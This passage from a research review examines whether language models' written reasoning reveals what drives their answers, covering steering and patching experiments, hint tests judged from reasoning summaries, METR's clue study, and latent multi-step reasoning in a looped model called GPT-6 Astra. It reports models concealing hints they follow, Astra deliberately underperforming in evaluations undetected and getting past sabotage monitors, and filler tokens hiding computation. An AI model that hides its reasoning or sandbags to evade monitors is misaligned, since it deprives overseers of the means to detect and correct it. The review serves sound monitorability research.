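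Successful interventions can also mislead. Kang and colleagues cite work by Makelov and colleagues in which changing a representation that normally has no effect activated a dormant pathway and changed the output. A successful steering experiment may therefore show only that a direction can change the answer, not that the model uses it without intervention.

### What a failed intervention shows

Han and colleagues handled a failed experiment well. On their logic puzzles, they tried to steer Qwen3.5-4B along the direction that would most increase their probe's score for a different candidate. Before interpreting any result, they tested the method at the token where the model was about to write its answer, where steering should work if it works anywhere. It changed none of 400 answers there, although it did have some effect on the model, changing the next token in 20 of 400 cases elsewhere.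 Because the method failed this test, they called the experiment uninterpretable and drew no conclusion about whether the probe's signal influences the answer.

Without such a check, a failure could mean that the model doesn't use the information, or that it uses it in a form the probe's direction doesn't capture. *ChainSearch* (2026) notes that a direction that reveals whether an answer is correct may not be the best one for steering, so it also builds directions by optimising them to produce the right answer. Nguyen and colleagues found that how well a probe predicted mentions of a hint on GPQA had no relationship to how well steering worked.

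The steering strength may also be wrong. Steering raised the rate from 76% to 93% on 100 cases in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), where "faithfulness" concerns the model's assigned task rather than its written reasoning. In a finer test, the effect collapsed at about twice the best strength, so a researcher who tried only that strength might have concluded that the direction did nothing.

The failure on GPT-OSS-20B is hard to interpret for these reasons. The model's reasoning may override its early answer, but Cox and colleagues also allow that their method may be too weak for reasoning models. Jia and Mu's result is more informative because they varied the layer and strength and compared the probe's direction with random ones. Their result makes it unlikely that adding this one direction controls how Gemma handles a planted error, but it doesn't rule out control through several directions,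 as their follow-up suggests, or through some other kind of change.

After steering failed, Han and colleagues tried patching. They replaced the hidden state from just before the model named one candidate with the state from just before it named another. The model then named the second candidate in 70.0% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% with no intervention.

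The first result is unsurprising, since the state just before a name has to encode that name. Han and colleagues don't conclude from the second result that the final decision lies somewhere else, because they hadn't decided beforehand how small a change would count as no effect. They had also replaced the state at only one token and one layer, and the model could still use the puzzle and the rest of its reasoning.

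## Checks on models whose reasoning is summarised or unwritten

Reading or patching a hidden state requires access to the model's internals. Most experiments with probes have therefore used open models, many with fewer than 35 billion parameters. Outsiders can't read the hidden states of the strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and for most of the recent ones they can read only a summary of the raw reasoning.

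### What outsiders can still check

Someone who has only a summary of a model's reasoning can't use a probe or a lens, or run most of the tests that change the reasoning. For example, she can't cut a trace after its fourth sentence if she can't see the trace. Saffarini ran a corruption test on closed Claude and GPT models, but the test gave them reasoning to follow, so it reveals little about the reasoning they write themselves.

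She can still change the prompt. If she asks the planet question fifty times with the teacher's opinion and fifty times without it, the difference in how often the model answers D measures the hint's effect, whatever the trace looks like. Some models also let her turn the reasoning off, which is like forcing an answer before the first sentence. If the model is working as an agent, she can check what it did. But she has to rely on the summary to find out how the hint changed the answer.

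When an LLM judge reads a summary of a model's reasoning, its label depends on both the model and the summariser. Suppose the raw trace mentions the teacher in its first sentence and then spends ten paragraphs on astronomy. The summary might report only that the model compared the gas giants and chose Saturn. A judge reading that summary would say that the model hid the hint, even though the raw trace mentions it. The opposite error seems less likely, because the summariser would have to invent a mention. A label of "acknowledged" is therefore better evidence about the raw reasoning than a label of "not acknowledged". Developers have both texts, so they could measure the error by having the same judge label each trace and its summary.

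### Hint tests on recent models

Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, had said that recent Claude models used hints too rarely for hint tests to be informative. In 2026, researchers repeated the experiment by Chen, Benton and colleagues on ten Claude models, ten GPT models, four Gemini models and six open-weight models, and found that all 30 still followed hints. The models tested included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 but not GPT-6 Astra.

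The experiment used multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA-Diamond with six hints, such as a user's opinion or leaked grading code. A question counted only if the hint pointed to a different option from the one the model chose without it. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged whether the reasoning both mentioned the hint and depended on it.

The newer Claude models followed hints less often than the older ones, but far more often than the system cards suggested. In one test, a black square marked the correct answer in ten example questions, then a wrong option in the real question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose that option 24% of the time. Leaked grading code influenced it far more than any other wrong hint, while a user's wrong opinion had almost no effect. The GPT-5.6 models and Gemini's Flash models were among those that followed wrong hints most often.

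All 30 models acknowledged the hints they followed more often when the hint was wrong than when it was right, by a median of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap came from the method. A correct hint counts only on questions the model first got wrong, and models sometimes get such questions right on a second try without help. When the researchers dropped every question a model solved in any of five attempts without the hint, the gap fell to 19 points. When they counted any mention of the hint, whether or not the reasoning depended on it, the gap was about 21 points. They made these corrections separately, so the gap might be smaller with both. There were also few correct-hint questions, with 14 to 63 on MMLU for every model except Sonnet 4.5.

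A plausible reason for the remaining gap is that a correct hint helps a model find a sound argument, which supports the answer without any mention of the hint. A wrong hint leads to no sound argument, so the model has to make up a flawed one or refer to the hint. If this is right, studies that use only wrong hints, as Young's did, will overestimate how openly models acknowledge the correct hints they follow.

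For Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Sonnet 5, Fable 5 and all the GPT and Gemini models, the judge read summaries. The researchers warn that these rates can't be compared directly with rates from raw reasoning, but they argue that the difference between correct and wrong hints should still hold if the summaries are mostly accurate. That seems reasonable, especially since the same difference appeared in models whose raw reasoning the judge could read. The trend within the GPT models is much harder to interpret. GPT-5's summaries mentioned the hints it followed fairly often, while those of the GPT-5.6 models rarely did. The newer models' reasoning may mention hints less often, but a summariser that leaves out more would produce the same result.

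The measured rate of acknowledgement also depended on the judge. On the same DeepSeek-R1 traces, Claude 3 Opus found much less acknowledgement than Claude Opus 4.8 did, and its rate was close to the one Chen and colleagues published. This supports Young's suggestion that different judging explains part of the gap between their rate and Young's. The difference in judging doesn't explain why DeepSeek-R1 also followed wrong hints far less often than in the original study.

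### When the model has to write

A model can use any of these hints without writing out its reasoning, so there is little reason to expect the text to mention them. The main case for trusting written reasoning comes from *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It concerns tasks that the model can't do without writing out its reasoning.

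METR gave models mathematics problems that they had failed in all ten attempts, along with a clue to the answer. The answers were whole numbers rather than multiple-choice options, so a model that got one right had almost certainly used the clue. There were 131 clues of varying difficulty. In one, an email quotes a puzzle about a donkey eating pasta and says that the target answer is the puzzle's solution plus four. To test whether a clue required written reasoning, METR asked each model to solve only the clue, without writing any reasoning, and recorded the probability it assigned to the right answer. If the probability was 1% or less, METR counted the clue as requiring written reasoning. For each of the three clues that METR took from Anthropic's earlier tests, the probability was 99% or more.

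METR examined 21,272 traces with clues that a model could use only by writing out its reasoning. Only three traces plausibly omitted both the reasoning steps and any mention of the clue, and METR says it may have mislabelled those three.

This standard is looser than the one in the hint tests. A model that claims to have seen the calculation in a dream, and then carries it out in full, passes because its steps are visible. When METR asked only whether the trace mentioned the clue, models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues. The count of three could also be too low. OpenAI's o3 screened the traces first as an LLM judge, and people reviewed only those it marked unfaithful, so they would have missed any unfaithful traces it passed.

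Even so, the result changes what a faithfulness test should measure. Hint tests check whether the text mentions a known influence, whereas METR checked whether the model could have done the same thing without the text. If it couldn't, some of its reasoning has to appear in the text, where a monitor can look for it even when the model misdescribes what it is doing. Korbak and colleagues made this argument from the models' architecture, and METR's experiment tests it fairly directly.

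METR also asked o3 to detect clue use without showing it the clue. It correctly identified 99.3% of the traces that used a clue and 96.2% of those that didn't. The test's design may have made this easier, because the traces that used a clue came from problems the model couldn't solve, while the others came from problems it sometimes could. A correct answer after a failed attempt is suspicious regardless of what the trace says about a clue. If only one run in a thousand used a clue, a detector with these error rates would raise about 38 false alarms for each real case.

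The models were Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B, all from the first half of 2025. METR also had to use an unnatural prompt to make them use the clues, because Sonnet 3.7 otherwise ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time. The larger problem is that whether a clue requires written reasoning depends on the model, so a later model may easily solve in its head a clue that Sonnet 3.7 could solve only by writing out its reasoning.

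### How much models can do without writing

In 2024, models struggled to answer even two-step questions without written reasoning. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) points out that this mattered for safety because, if the limit were fundamental, many complex agent tasks would need written reasoning too. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* reports that later models could answer two- and three-step questions without written reasoning, so the limit wasn't fundamental. These models did better when the prompt repeated the question or added meaningless filler.

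OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can do considerably more. One tester wrote 24 questions that each require a chain of facts, told Astra and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol to answer at once, and confirmed that neither had used any reasoning tokens. One question asks for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one after whom a city's airport is named, and the tester made the city harder and harder to identify:

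| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Names it as Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The capital farthest down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

The tester puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five steps when some of the facts are obscure, compared with two or three for Sol. This was not a systematic study, and Astra may have skipped steps in some of the questions. The tester made up the questions, and so doubts that Astra had memorised them. Accuracy also falls steadily as the chain gets longer, which looks more like computation than recall. Neither model could decode a short cipher that a patient person could solve on paper.

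Other researchers ran Astra without written reasoning on 37 benchmarks to estimate its time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. Their best guess is 15 to 40 minutes, compared with about three minutes for GPT-5.5, but it depends heavily on an assumption about longer tasks. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, which left too few hard tasks to fit a curve well. The fit to the short-answer tasks gave 2.5 hours. The estimate fell to 19 minutes when the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks of longer tasks and assumed that Astra would fail all of them.

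The raw scores are better evidence. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 scored 39% on competition mathematics and Astra scored 77%. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, they scored 1% and 55%. The gap was much smaller on sudoku, where they scored 25% and 31%. Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt as filler raised Astra's mathematics score by another 12 points. The extra tokens gave it more room to compute, but a judge reading them would see only a list of numbers.

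### Why this is happening, and control over the text

OpenAI researchers studied the causes in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, November 2026). They measured how well models perform without written reasoning and how well models can control what their written reasoning looks like. Performance without written reasoning improved with some changes of architecture and with lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after its initial training. Developers try to lower perplexity because better prediction generally makes a better model. Reinforcement learning and training on other models' text could increase control over the written reasoning. The researchers call both measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become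 more capable.

In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link with perplexity and asks all the leading developers to publish their own figures. If the link holds, ordinary progress will be enough to weaken written reasoning as evidence.

As recently as March 2026, models had poor control over their written reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested whether 13 models could follow rules about their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. The models complied in between 0.1% and 15.4% of traces. Many noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the rule, then kept breaking it. In one open model, reinforcement learning on mathematics cut compliance more than tenfold, the opposite of what Pachocki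 and colleagues warn about. The effect may depend on what the training rewards.

By September, OpenAI had reported in Astra's system card that the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI's testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past internal monitors on sabotage tasks. These tests are much closer to what a monitor has to deal with than tests of whether a model can follow a rule about lowercase letters, which is very different from hiding a plan.

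The UK's AI Security Institute has found a similar trend in its own tests: Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone, so the latter is a poor substitute.

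Outsiders therefore depend increasingly on what developers disclose. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, asked developers to evaluate how well their models' reasoning can be monitored and to report the results. Constantin (2026) writes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the EU's code of practice has developers file such results with the EU's AI Office.

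### More room for probes and judges to disagree

Suppose Astra and Sol both answer the Belgrade question with written reasoning that names the inventor, counts the letters and then gives the element. A judge would conclude that both models reached the answer in the last sentence. Sol usually can't answer without those steps, so a probe on its hidden states would probably find the answer late too. Astra can, so a probe might find the answer before the first word of its reasoning. The two texts could be identical and get the same label from the judge, even though their latent labels differ.

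Boppana and colleagues found this kind of gap, where the two labels can differ without either being wrong, mostly on easy questions that a model could answer from memory. But how easy a question is depends on the model. As models do more without writing, more questions will be like the easy ones, and models will more often have the answer before their written reasoning begins.

As with recall questions, an early answer that matches the final one doesn't show that Astra ignores what it writes. An outsider can still find out how far the problem extends by asking the same questions with reasoning turned off. If the model then fails, METR's argument still applies and the written reasoning is likely to show part of the work. If it succeeds, it may not have needed the explanation that the judge labelled.

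### Loops and hidden steps

The argument that long reasoning must pass through the text assumes that a model's layers limit how many steps it can take without writing. Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, a model that sends each token through the same block of layers several times. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) explains the design and questions whether it has much to do with hidden reasoning. OpenAI attributes Astra's ability to greater intelligence rather than to looping. The tester who wrote the chain questions finds that explanation unsatisfying, because some mechanism has to allow the additional steps.

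Looping by itself only raises the limit. A block of 20 layers that runs four times gives the same depth as 80 ordinary layers, after which the model still has to write something down. What matters more is which earlier results a new token can read. If its first pass through the block can read only first-pass results from earlier tokens, the limit stays at 80. Some looped designs save memory by letting every pass read the final results of earlier tokens. The second token can then start where the first one finished, and the third where the second finished:

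$$D_{\text{separate}}=RL,\qquad D_{\text{shared}}\le nRL$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers in the block, $R$ is the number of passes and $n$ is the number of tokens. $D$ is the length of the longest chain of computation that doesn't depend on the content of the written tokens. Over 100 tokens, the limit in the example rises from 80 layers to 8,000, and the tokens could be harmless filler. Public reassurances about Astra cite the limited depth of its computation but don't specify which results the model can use at each token, or whether the limit applies to one token or to the whole response.

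Other models reason in hidden states by design. Such a model feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input instead of choosing a token, often for several steps, and produces words only for the answer. An LLM judge therefore has no written reasoning to read, and no one can check whether the reasoning mentions a hint.

Researchers can still test dependence in these models by patching in the matching hidden step from another question, and timing by forcing an answer after each step. Both tests need access to the model, and patching needs even more caution than usual because the new vector may be unlike anything the model would have produced.

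Researchers would also need to repeat these tests during training. Developers often build such a model by starting with written steps and replacing them with hidden ones a few at a time, rewarding only a correct final answer. The model might learn to do the same reasoning in the hidden steps, or it might learn a shortcut from question to answer that doesn't use them. Accuracy could rise in both cases, and only a dependence test at each stage would distinguish them.

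A lens or a second model could translate the hidden steps into words for a judge to read. As with a summary, if the translation didn't mention a hint, the judge would not know whether the hint was also missing from the reasoning. The developer can check a summary against the original text, but hidden steps have no original text, so the only way to check a translation is to change the hidden states and see whether the model behaves as the translation predicts.
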